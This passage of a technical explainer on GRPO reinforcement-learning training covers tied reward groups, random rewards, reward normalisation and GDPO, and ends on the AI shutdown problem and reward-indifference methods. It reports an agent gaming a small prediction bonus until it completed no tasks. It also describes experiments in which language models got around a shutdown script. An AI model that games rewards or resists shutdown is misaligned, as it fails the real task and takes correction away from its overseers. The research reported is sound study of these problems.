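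| 0.99 | 96.1% | 92.3% | 85.1% |

The formula is symmetric, so a prompt the model solves 10% of the time produces ties as often as one it solves 90% of the time. Doubling the group from 8 to 16 answers more than halves the rate of ties when the model solves the prompt 90% of the time, but reduces it only slightly at 99%.

Putting the model's average success rate into the formula underestimates how often groups tie. If a model always solves half its prompts and never solves the other half, every group ties, but the formula uses the average of 0.5 and predicts ties in only 0.8% of groups of eight. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, prove that variation between prompts can only raise the tie rate, because the formula's curve bends upwards. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter language model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.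 With two answers per prompt and an average success rate of 32.5%, the formula predicted ties in 56% of groups, but 90% tied. In one run with four answers per prompt, 69% of 800 groups tied, with all four answers wrong in 55% of the groups and all four right in 15%.

He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained Qwen2.5 models with groups of eight answers and measured collapse as the share of groups in a batch whose rewards do not vary. This share ranged from 28% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 45% for one with 0.5 billion.

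They also measured how well the rate over the first 100 training steps predicts final accuracy on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition-style problems. Across 245 configurations it explained 62% of the variation (R² = 0.617). The fitted line is

$$\text{final accuracy (\%)} = 51.4 - 29.6 \times \text{early collapse rate},$$

so a rise in the rate from 0.2 to 0.4 goes with a loss of about 6 points. The configurations combine five model sizes, seven difficulty levels and seven group sizes, however. A small model on hard problems gets many all-wrong groups and would also score poorly for other reasons. The correlation makes the rate a useful early warning, but it probably overstates how much accuracy the ties cost by themselves. Experiments that change only the treatment of tied groups are better evidence.

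### Getting an update out of a tied group

**Skipping tied prompts.** Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic checkers, note that DAPO, a GRPO variant, filters out tied groups and keeps sampling until it has enough mixed ones. This doesn't make any single update wrong, but it shifts the mix of prompts towards those the model solves about half the time. A prompt the model solves with probability p = 0.99 yields a mixed group only 8% of the time, so training does little to keep such prompts solved. Prompts the model never solves drop out completely.

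In a comparison by He and colleagues on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with three runs per method, standard GRPO reached 65.0% on MATH-500. Dropping the tied groups gave 67.1%. DAPO's resampling gave 68.3%, but the model had to generate 1.8 times as many answers.

Sampling larger groups of answers requires more computation but no change to the rewards or the advantage formula. When Nie and colleagues went from four to eight answers per prompt, GRPO's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 28.4% to 81.7%. The untrained model scored 25.5%, so training with groups of four had barely helped.

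**A fixed advantage.** Nie and colleagues also tried giving every correct answer an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1, whatever the rest of the group earned. To see what this does in a tied group, apply the proof above to the correct answers alone. Their probabilities sum to p instead of 1, and the average directions become

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta \mid \text{correct}\big] = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta \mid \text{wrong}\big] = -\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{1-p}.$$

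Making every answer in an all-correct group more likely therefore raises p on average, as does making every answer in an all-wrong group less likely. A tied group thus carries information about how to improve, unless p is exactly 0 or 1, in which case these average effects are zero and the updates only cause drift.

The fixed advantage equals 2(r − 0.5), which is twice the difference between the reward and a constant baseline of one half. A constant baseline doesn't change the average update, so this fix adds noise but no bias. On a prompt the model nearly always solves, the baseline is too low, and the update pushes the model toward whichever correct answers it happened to sample. On a prompt it almost never solves, the update pushes it away from the wrong answers it sampled without indicating a better one.

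With four answers per prompt, the fixed advantage reached 73.8% on GSM8K, against 28.4% for standard GRPO. Over seven runs of each, the worst run with the fixed advantage scored 64.6% and the best GRPO run 30.6%. Nie and colleagues calculate that at p = 0.25 the fixed advantage gives an average push only about 40% stronger than GRPO's, so they attribute the gap to its effect in groups where every answer earns the same reward. A third method, which gives tied answers only ±1/4, scored 45.9%, which fits that explanation.

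With eight answers per prompt, the gain shrinks to about 4 points (85.8% against 81.7%), so the fixed advantage is mainly useful where generating answers takes a lot of compute. Most of its benefit also seems to come from finding known solutions more reliably, since the chance that one answer is correct rose by 11.9 points, while the chance that at least one of 100 is correct rose by 2.2.

He and colleagues propose adding made-up rewards, called virtual reward samples, to a tied group when computing its mean and standard deviation. These rewards belong to no answer, so they influence the model only through the advantages of the real answers. When slightly more than half of the groups in a batch tie, the method adds six virtual rewards to each tied group of eight. Their formula then gives every answer an advantage of +0.73 in an all-correct group and −0.73 in an all-wrong group. In all-wrong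 groups the virtual rewards are at most 0.1, but this limit doesn't affect the advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it.

The result is a fixed advantage for tied groups only, somewhat smaller than ±1. Hu and colleagues do something similar by adding a reward of 0 and a reward of 1 to each group, which gives eight tied answers an advantage of ±0.33 before further scaling. Virtual samples bias the update, as He and colleagues acknowledge. For any single prompt the extra push is still towards a higher p on average, so the bias is the extra weight given to nearly solved and nearly hopeless prompts.

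In the comparison with DAPO, training with virtual samples reached 74.1% on MATH-500 without generating extra answers. On a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy rose from 58.6% to 60.8% when only the all-correct groups were repaired, to 63.2% when only the all-wrong groups were repaired, and to 67.2% when both were.

Even with virtual samples, five of the six models scored lower on GSM8K than before training. Standard GRPO reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 80.2% to 49.8%, and virtual samples raised it only to 59.3%. The reported gains of 4 to 6 points are relative to a GRPO baseline that had already damaged some abilities.

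**Adding zeros.** *Save Your Saturated Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests several ways of learning from prompts that a model already solves, using only maths problems on which all eight sampled answers were correct. One method adds two or three rewards of zero to the group's statistics. With three zeros, each of the eight correct answers has an advantage of +0.61, so training reinforces everything the model does on these problems. Another method adds a reward model's score to the checker's reward, and a third replaces two of the eight answers with wrong ones that the model wrote on request. The table gives average scores over eight tests.

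| Training on already solved problems | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| Standard GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| Three added zeros | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| Added reward-model score | 29.6 | 40.2 |
| Deliberately wrong answers | 31.5 | 41.2 |

The added zeros helped the smaller model but wiped out almost all of GRPO's gain on the larger one. With two zeros, the larger model scored 32.9, below its untrained score. This unreliability is not surprising, because pushing a model towards whatever it already writes is close to the committal behaviour that a low baseline causes.

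The wrong answers worked best on both models, probably because they give the update a contrast between good and bad solutions. They are also biased, because the model writes them when told to be wrong, so they may not resemble the mistakes it would make by itself.

### Random rewards that raised test scores

Rewarding answers by coin toss gives every answer the same average reward, so the proof above applies and the average policy gradient is zero. Individual updates are not zero, because the rewards within a group differ. The model should therefore drift at random and probably get worse.

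In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. With rewards for correct answers, 300 steps of GRPO raised its score by 29.1 points. With rewards of 0 or 1 assigned by coin toss, it rose by 21.4 points. Setting the probability of a reward to 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001 also eventually gave gains of 15 to 20 points. At a probability of 0, every answer earned the same reward and the model did not change, as advantage collapse predicts. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

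Part of the gain may come from a low starting point. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if training improves reasoning, it should at least beat methods that need no training, such as showing the model a few worked examples. Results from Shao and colleagues support this objection. When they forced Qwen2.5-Math-7B to begin each answer with a sentence saying it would use Python, its score rose by 15.0 points without any training. But a low starting point doesn't explain how random rewards could have moved the model in a useful direction.

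**The training algorithm favours what the model already does often.** GRPO limits how far one batch of answers can change the policy by using clipping, which removes any further upward push on a word's probability once it has grown by a set proportion, such as 20%. With that limit, a word with probability 0.6 can rise by 0.12, but a word with probability 0.01 can rise by only 0.002. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping gives random rewards a non-zero average effect, which strengthens the model's most frequent behaviour.

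Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, although it cannot run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers included code, and 60.9% of those were correct, a much higher share than among answers without code. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to 95.6%. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* (2026) mainly attributes the accuracy gains to this increase and adds that such gains need not reflect any real improvement in ability.

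The explanation also fits a case where random rewards failed. Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose version, writes code in 92.2% of its answers, but only 39.9% of those answers are correct, compared with 61.5% of its answers in plain words. Strengthening its most common way of answering should not help it, and random rewards were the only kind that did not clearly improve it.

Direct tests of clipping have given mixed results. With clipping switched off, random rewards produced no comparable rise in accuracy over 650 steps, but Shao and colleagues report that runs without clipping vary so much that some improve by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that GRPO favours options that were likely to begin with, even in a simple choice task with no language model, while the plain policy gradient does not. In language models trained with random rewards, GRPO and the related method PPO raised or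 lowered accuracy considerably, while two other algorithms left it flat.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute the role of clipping. They derive upper bounds on its effect and conclude that it is too weak to act as a learning signal under random rewards. In their analysis, clipping makes the model's output more predictable, which does not by itself raise accuracy.

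*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains mainly to contamination, the presence of MATH-500 problems in the model's original training text. Random updates could then make it easier for the model to recall memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that this happens through a switch from general reasoning to retrieval.

To test for contamination, the 2025 work trained the same model on newly generated calculation problems that it could not have seen. Performance improved steadily with correct rewards, was unstable with random rewards, and collapsed with reversed rewards. This is good evidence that memorisation inflated the MATH-500 result, but it doesn't show whether random rewards can ever help on new problems.

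Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to ability the model already has, an explanation that doesn't depend on contamination or clipping. A model that is usually right produces few wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce, so training harms it less and is more likely to help. They found gains in Llama models and the reasoning model QwQ as well as in Qwen2.5-Math. *Mirage or Method?* likewise concludes that such surprising results depend on how well the model could do the task before training, which it measures by the chance that at least one of several answers is correct.

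Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested these accounts on two saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of general pre-training and one from shortly after the model started on a curated, more task-focused mixture of text. Both versions then trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the later version had generated the answers, it gained an average of 13.7 points on new, synthetic maths problems across 16 runs, and the earlier version gained 2.9. When the earlier version had generated them, the later version gained 4.5 points and the earlier one 0.6. Contamination cannot fully explain gains on newly generated problems. The number of wrong answers rewarded by chance cannot fully explain the results either, since both versions learned from the same answers, so something about the model being trained must also matter.

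In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the maths questions with random tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, training with random rewards raised the model's score from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, its score never went above 23%. The instruction appears to bring out behaviour that random updates can strengthen, even when there is no problem to solve.

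The highest figures need caution because they come from the best of many runs. When the later OLMo version trained on its own answers, its best run gained 43.5 points, about three times the average. Picking the best run by its test score uses the correct answers, even though the reward doesn't. The later version's average gains are smaller but still clearly positive, so they are better evidence that random rewards can help.

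The explanations are compatible, and the evidence suggests each accounts for part of the effect. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a useful habit that training could strengthen, and probably some memorised answers it could recall. Random updates cannot bring out a better behaviour in a model that has none within reach.

Rewards with even a little information behave more predictably. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker by two error rates, the share of wrong answers it accepts and the share of correct answers it rejects. If errors do not otherwise depend on the answer, the average reward gap between correct and wrong answers is

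$$J = 1 - (\text{share of wrong answers accepted}) - (\text{share of correct answers rejected}).$$

J is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for a fair coin. The survey reports an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 75.85% on MATH-500 with clean rewards and still reached 72.02% when the rewards were reversed for 40% of the questions. With half of the rewards reversed, the model did not learn.

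## How normalisation can hide differences between unequal rewards

A GRPO group with unequal rewards contributes to training, but the size of its advantages need not reflect how much the rewards differ, because GRPO divides each reward's deviation from the group mean by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Multiplying every reward by 100 also multiplies the deviations and the standard deviation by 100, so the advantages stay the same. A gap of 0.01 between two answers can therefore change the model as much as a gap of 100.

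### Two reward levels

Suppose a fraction ρ of the answers in a group earn a reward H and the rest earn a lower reward L. The mean is L + ρ(H − L), so the better answers lie (1 − ρ)(H − L) above it and the others lie ρ(H − L) below it. The variance is the average squared deviation:

$$d^2 = \rho(1-\rho)^2(H-L)^2 + (1-\rho)\rho^2(H-L)^2 = \rho(1-\rho)(H-L)^2.$$

Dividing each deviation by d cancels the gap H − L:

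$$A_{\text{high}} = \frac{(1-\rho)(H-L)}{(H-L)\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}, \qquad A_{\text{low}} = -\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}.$$

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives these formulas for rewards of 1 and 0, but they hold for any two values. If two of eight programs in the software task are excellent and six are passable, the excellent ones have an advantage of +1.73 and the passable ones −0.58, whether an excellent program earns 1.01 or 1,000. Likewise, in a group of only refusals and wrong answers, the size of the penalty for a wrong answer does not affect the advantages.

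When a group has three reward levels, the size of the top reward matters, but its effect is limited. For example, one failed program, two passable ones and one excellent one might receive rewards of 0, 1, 1 and H.

| H | Advantage of the failed program | Advantage of each passable program | Advantage of the excellent program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.41 | 0 | +1.41 |
| 10 | −0.74 | −0.49 | +1.72 |
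| 100 | −0.59 | −0.57 | +1.73 |

A lemma in *OmniVerifier-C1* (2026) confirms that normalising never changes the order of the rewards. But no normalised advantage in a group of four can exceed √3, or about 1.73, so raising H from 10 to 100 barely strengthens the push towards excellence. It also removes nearly all of the difference in advantage between failing and passing.

With two levels, only the share of good answers still influences the update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work this out for rewards of 0 and 1. Let s₊ be the average direction that makes the good answers more likely, and s₋ the same for the others. Weighting each direction by its advantage and averaging over the group gives

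$$\text{with division: } \sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}\,(s_+ - s_-), \qquad \text{without division: } (H-L)\,\rho(1-\rho)\,(s_+ - s_-).$$

In their case, H − L in the second formula is 1. When one answer in eight is right, the weight in the first formula is 66% of its maximum and the weight in the second is 44%. The division gives relatively more weight to prompts that the model almost never or almost always solves. Bay and Yearick calculate that on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, the division raises these prompts' share of the training signal from 13.9% to 24.7%.

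### Adding several rewards together

Developers who use several rewards usually apply GRPO to the sum. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, argues that this loses information. In its example, a model writes two answers to a question, and each answer gets two rewards of 0 or 1, for a total of 0, 1 or 2.

With two answers, the mean lies halfway between their rewards and the standard deviation is proportional to the gap. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that dividing by the standard deviation then keeps only the sign of the difference. The totals (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all become (−0.71, 0.71). When compared with an answer that meets neither goal, an answer that meets both gets the same credit as an answer that meets only one.

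The two-level formula gives ±1 here because it computes the variance by dividing by the number of answers, G. GDPO's example uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1 instead. *SPPO* (2026) shows that this makes the standard deviation larger by a factor of √(G/(G − 1)), which is √2 for two answers.

Liu and colleagues propose Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), which normalises each reward separately within the group, adds the results, and then normalises again over the whole training batch. Before the batch step, the advantages of the better answer are as follows.

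| Totals of the two answers | Add, then divide (GRPO) | Add, subtract the mean only | Normalise separately, then add (GDPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

GRPO's direction is right in all three cases, but it loses the strength of the signal relative to other prompts, because a group with a large reward gap counts no more than a group with a small one.

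In *BalCapRLa*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) also criticise GRPO, proving that it cannot distinguish two answers whose rewards have the same sum, however different the individual rewards are. They prove that normalising each reward separately can distinguish such answers. Whether GRPO's behaviour is a defect depends on what the designer wants. Adding two rewards already implies that a point of one counts the same as a point of the other, so an agent that maximises the sum should be indifferent between equal totals.

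Separate normalisation also preserves less than Liu and colleagues suggest. In their example, three answers receive (1, 1, 0) from one reward and (0, 0, 1) from another, so every total is 1. They state that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here, but the second reward is 1 minus the first, so its normalised values are the first reward's with the signs reversed, and the two sum to zero for each answer.

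More seriously, separate normalisation can change the order of the answers. Suppose 8 of 16 answers are correct, and all but one, a correct answer, stay within a length limit. After normalisation, correct answers get +1 for correctness and wrong ones get −1, while the 15 short answers get +0.26 for length and the long one gets −√15, about −3.87. The long correct answer ends up at −2.87, far below a short wrong answer at −0.74, although both had a total reward of 1 before normalisation. Each reward's influence now depends on how rarely answers in the group pass or fail it, which the designer did not choose. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) makes the related objection that GDPO still weights the rewards implicitly, so conflicting rewards still interfere with each other.

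### How GDPO performed

Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool calling, where a model must choose a function and fill in its arguments. They trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models on 4,000 examples, with four answers per question and five runs per method. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. On a separate benchmark, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 17.9% to 30.2% with GRPO and to 32.8% with GDPO. The share of answers in the correct format was 76.3% with GRPO and 80.7% with GDPO. For the 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's advantage over GRPO was smaller, at 1.7 points for accuracy and 0.6 points for format.

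The mathematics test used two competing rewards, one for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps with 16 answers per problem, then scored them on five benchmarks. GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten of the 15 comparisons and less accurate in four, with one tie. Models trained with GDPO also exceeded the length limit less often in every comparison. GDPO's largest accuracy advantage was on AIME, a hard high-school competition, where DeepSeek-R1-1.5B scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. The model had scored 29.8% before this training, so GDPO mostly avoided a loss of accuracy that GRPO caused. With both methods, all three models ended less accurate on AIME than they started, but their answers were much shorter.

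On programming problems, with rewards for passing tests and for length, GDPO's test pass rate was 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher than GRPO's on four benchmarks. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were within a point of each other, but GDPO produced fewer crashes and fewer overlong answers.

Results from other groups are mixed. Ye and colleagues at Apple trained models to describe images with three continuous rewards and found that separate normalisation worked better than plain GRPO. In *Two is better than one* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with separate normalisation held its peak accuracy, while the version that added the rewards before normalising peaked early and then declined. The paper's explanation is that the reward with more variance dominates the sum.

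In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained four sizes of a coding model with seven rewards. Averaged over four benchmarks, GDPO was within 0.2 points of GRPO at three sizes and 1.6 points ahead at the largest.

Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from training on a small budget, reports four failed attempts to train a search agent with a home-made version of separate reward normalisation. Verma blames the failures on the way the rewards depend on each other, because an agent that searches well also supports its answers better and uses more resources, so the separately normalised signals partly cancel. The evidence is thin, since one attempt crashed and another ran out of memory.

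### When an easy reward crowds out a hard one

In the mathematics test, both methods reached a nearly perfect length reward within about 100 steps on DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, while correctness fell. Liu and colleagues then tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model prioritise correctness by keeping its weight at 1 and lowering the weight on length to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The first two reductions had little effect, and even at 0.25 the model exceeded the length limit in only about 4–5% of its AIME answers, compared with 85.6% before training.

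GRPO's normalisation partly explains why lowering the length reward's weight did little. If every answer in a group is wrong, the total reward is the length reward times its weight, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. But lowering the weight also did little under GDPO, which applies weights after normalising.

A simpler reason is that shorter answers can gain more reward than the model loses through lower accuracy. With equal weights, GRPO reduced the share of overlong AIME answers by 83.5 points and accuracy by 5.2 points. At those rates, the gain in length reward outweighs the lost accuracy at any length weight above about 0.06. This figure is only a rough guide because it comes from test scores rather than training rewards, but it is far below the lowest weight that Liu and colleagues tried.

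Their remedy is to give the length reward only if the answer is also correct. With equally weighted plain rewards, a short wrong answer and a long correct answer both earn 1. Under the conditional, or gated, reward, the short wrong answer earns 0, so brevity no longer makes up for an error. If every answer in a group is wrong, they all earn the same reward, and training on that group no longer favours brevity. The table gives results for DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME.

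| Length reward | Weight on length | GRPO accuracy | GRPO over the limit | GDPO accuracy | GDPO over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Plain | 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |
| Gated | 1 | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| Gated | 0.25 | 56.8% | 51.2% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

The untrained model scored 55.4%, higher than any run with the plain reward. With gating, the weight also worked as a designer would expect, since more answers ran long after each reduction, averaged over all five benchmarks.

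Gating helped accuracy under both methods. Over the five benchmarks, gated GRPO with a weight of 0.25 averaged 70.6% accuracy and gated GDPO with a weight of 1 averaged 70.4%. However, 20.2% of GRPO's answers exceeded the length limit, compared with 4.9% of GDPO's. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore seems to come from gating, and the gain in brevity from normalising each reward separately.

Other developers also gate rewards. Ye and colleagues give their reward for good writing only if the caption's length is close enough to that of a reference caption, which discourages captions that are too short or too long. Verma's best search agent had a reward gated on correctness.

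### Small returns with large advantages

Normalisation can also inflate differences that ought to be negligible. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, studied this in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent carries out household tasks. Success earns 10 and failure earns 0. At each step the agent also predicts what it will observe next, and a program scores the prediction between 0 and 1. If Φ_t is the score at step t, the agent receives a bonus of

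$$\lambda(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}), \qquad \lambda = 0.1.$$

The bonuses telescope, like those in potential-based shaping, and can add at most 0.1 to the return, or 1% of the reward for success. The shaping guarantee does not strictly apply because the score depends on the agent's own predictions. Still, the bonus looks too small to matter.

In a group where every attempt fails, though, the bonus is almost the only thing that differs. If attempt i has a total score change of s_i, its return is λs_i, and

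$$A_i = \frac{\lambda s_i - \lambda \bar{s}}{\lambda \sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s},$$

where s̄ and σ_s are the mean and standard deviation of the score changes. The coefficient λ cancels. (A small penalty for invalid actions also varies within such groups, so the cancellation is exact only when the bonus varies much more than the penalty does.)

Suppose four failed attempts earn bonuses of 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09. Their advantages are −1.18, −0.59, +0.29 and +1.47, so the last attempt is strongly reinforced for predicting well. If the first attempt had succeeded and earned 10, the other three would have advantages between −0.59 and −0.57. The advantages of the attempts with bonuses of 0.02 and 0.09 differ by about 2.06 when all four attempts fail and by about 0.016 when the first succeeds.

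Wang's agents used an implementation that normalises the individual step rewards of a whole group together, up to 200 values at a time, so advantages could grow even larger. The advantages reached magnitudes of 5 to 9, compared with about 0.1 without the division.

This created a feedback loop. The agent learned to stay where its predictions were easy, so it failed more often, which produced more groups where only the bonus differed. It ended up predicting perfectly, but it used all 50 steps and completed no tasks. Wang compares this to an old puzzle about why a creature that wants to avoid surprise does not just sit in a dark room. The collapse occurred in models of three sizes and with groups of 4, 8 and 16 attempts. Lowering λ to 0.03 or 0.01 did not help, as expected from the algebra.

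| Training of Qwen3-4B | Success in 140 test games |
|---|---|
| GRPO without the bonus (average of three runs) | 44.1% |
| GRPO with the bonus | 0.7% |
| Bonus, leaving out groups where every attempt failed | 40.7% |
| Bonus, normalised separately and limited in size (two runs) | 27.9%, 32.1% |
| Bonus, subtracting the mean without dividing | 52.9% |
| No bonus, subtracting the mean without dividing | 57.9% |

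The collapse is far larger than the differences between repeated runs, which were 4 to 17 points among models of this size that did not collapse. It also occurred in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where success fell from 60.4% to 1.0%. The smaller gaps in the table are less certain, because most rows come from a single run and every model belongs to the Qwen3 family. They do not support separate normalisation as a cure, since it prevented the collapse but left the agent worse than with no bonus.

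Wang also replaced the bonus with random noise of the same variance, which the agent could not influence. The success rate fell to about 23% in validation games during training but did not collapse. Complete collapse therefore seems to require both a small reward that the agent can raise by behaving badly and a division that enlarges it.

### Dropping the standard deviation

One fix is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as a GRPO variant called Dr. GRPO does. The advantages then keep the scale of the rewards, so the totals (0, 1) and (0, 2) give advantages of ±0.5 and ±1, and the bonuses in the failed group above give advantages within 0.05 of zero. In Wang's experiments, success recovered only if training left out the division from the start, and removing it after the collapse had no effect. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) adds that, without the division, the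 expected advantage is proportional to the true one, whereas dividing biases it in a way that depends on the current policy.

Removing the division does not recover distinctions lost when the rewards are added, since two answers with equal totals still get equal advantages. Liu and colleagues found that it barely increases the number of different advantage values as groups grow. In their tool-calling test, the model trained without the division scored 29.3% on accuracy, about the same as with GRPO, but none of its answers had the correct format, compared with 76.3% under GRPO.

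A likely reason is the same amplification that ruined Wang's agents. The format reward varies by 1 and the correctness reward by up to 6. When all the answers in a group are equally wrong, only the format differs, and dividing by the standard deviation makes that small difference count as much as a difference in correctness. Without the division, these groups have little influence compared with groups that differ in correctness. Amplifying a small reward helps when the designer wants the model to learn it, and the format reward is hard to exploit.

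Leaving out the division also makes the updates smaller. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that when only one answer in the group is right, the advantages shrink almost threefold in a group of eight and up to tenfold in groups of 64 to 128. A comparison that keeps the same step size therefore can't separate the effect of removing the division from the effect of smaller updates.

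One argument for keeping the division is that it works like an adaptive step size, as Ge, Liang and colleagues show in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026). For right-or-wrong rewards, the expected score on a prompt curves less sharply when the model nearly always or nearly never solves it, so a longer step is safe. In their mathematics experiments, dividing helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model but made no distinguishable difference at 7 billion. However, *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the division makes updates noisiest on prompts where rewards vary least.

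Hu, Jing and colleagues offer a compromise that still adds the rewards but changes the number GRPO divides by. The variance of a sum depends on the scale of each reward, so one large reward can dominate it. In their example with three rewards, the largest accounts for 91% of the total. They replace the variances and covariances with correlations, which don't depend on scale, and leave the differences between total rewards unchanged. If only one reward varies within a group, the divisor is 1, so the advantage is the difference from the mean and a tiny bonus produces only a tiny advantage. In their coding tests, the method beat GRPO by 0.8 to 4.2 points on average at every model size, but they did not test it on a bonus like Wang's.

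## Using reward to make an agent indifferent on purpose

Designers sometimes want an agent to be indifferent between two outcomes, though ties are mostly a nuisance in training. The standard example is an off switch. Suppose an agent expects a return of 10 if it finishes its job and 0 if its operator switches it off first, which happens half the time, so its expected return is 5. If it can disable the switch for a penalty of 1, its expected return rises to 9. It then has a reason to disable the switch, even though the designer never rewarded it for staying on. If the agent expected 10 in both cases, disabling the switch would only lower its return to 9.

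Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, argue that many learned goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. In their model, an agent reaches a new state where it can shut down or move on to other states that it never saw in training. Some reward functions that fit the training favour shutting down. Swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of a state the agent can keep returning to produces a function that fits the training equally well, but favours staying on if the agent discounts later rewards only slightly. With n states the agent can keep returning to, each original function has n swapped versions, so at least n/(n + 1) of the reward functions that fit the training favour avoiding shutdown.

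Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this count matters only if training is equally likely to produce each function. Trained models generalise, and one that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino one. Thorstad also discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that the next request would run a shutdown script. Three of the models got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Instructing them to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that clearer instructions removed the behaviour in three leading models. These results show that resistance can occur, but they give little indication of how often it would occur when the stakes are high.

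An agent that preferred to be switched off would also be a problem, because bad behaviour is an easy way to get switched off. The designer therefore needs to balance the rewards, not just penalise the agent for staying on.

### Compensating the agent for a change of reward

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe several ways to achieve this balance. One deals with an agent that works for one reward function, R, and later has to work for another, R′. In the off-switch example, R rewards finishing the job and R′ rewards shutting down tidily. When the change happens, the agent gets a single compensating reward

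$$C = V^*(R) - V(R'),$$

where V\*(R) is the highest return it could still have expected under the old reward, and V(R′) is the return it now expects under the new one.

If the job is worth 10 and a tidy shutdown is worth 1, the compensation is 9. The agent gets 10 if nobody presses the switch and 1 + 9 = 10 if somebody does. If a tidy shutdown were worth 20, the compensation would be −10, so the agent would also have no reason to provoke a shutdown. After the change, the compensation no longer depends on what the agent does, so a tidy shutdown still earns 1 more than an untidy one. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that such an agent acts optimally for R before the change and optimally for R′ after it.

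The main example is a robot at a concert venue. At the door it hands out wristbands to people old enough to drink, and later it serves drinks at the bar. Half the guests are adults, and a guest's appearance matches their true age group with probability 2/3. After the robot has decided, a human checks 1% of guests, corrects any mistake and gives the robot a reward of −1. The robot can ask for identification itself, but it also gets −1 for doing so. At the bar it gets +1 for serving someone with a wristband and −1 for serving someone without. The table gives its expected reward per guest.

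| | Wristbands for guests who look adult | Wristbands for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Fines at the door | −0.003 | −0.005 |
| Earnings at the bar | 0.500 | 0.995 |
| Total without compensation | 0.497 | 0.990 |
| Compensation | −0.500 | −0.995 |
| Total with compensation | −0.003 | −0.005 |

Without compensation, the robot gives everyone a wristband so that it can sell more drinks. Once a guest has passed the door, the robot can earn no more door reward from that guest, so the compensation is minus the robot's expected earnings at the bar. That is −1 for a guest with a wristband and 0 for a guest without one. This cancels the gain from extra wristbands, so the robot's choices at the door depend only on the fines. At the bar, the robot still earns more by serving only guests with wristbands.

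Another method is to give the agent the same reward whenever some event happens, whatever the agent does. Its choices then don't affect its reward in that case, so it behaves as if the event were impossible. For example, if the robot gets zero reward for every guest whom no human checks, it acts as if a human checked everyone and gives wristbands only to guests it believes are adults. This works only if the agent can't affect how likely the event is. Otherwise, the constant reward gives it an incentive to cause or prevent the event.

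### What the compensated agent has no reason to do

The compensation has to match the agent's expectations. If the designer values the rest of the job at 10 but the agent expects 12, the agent still expects to gain 2 by avoiding the switch. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require the compensation to be calculated with the agent's model of the world, even where that model is wrong.

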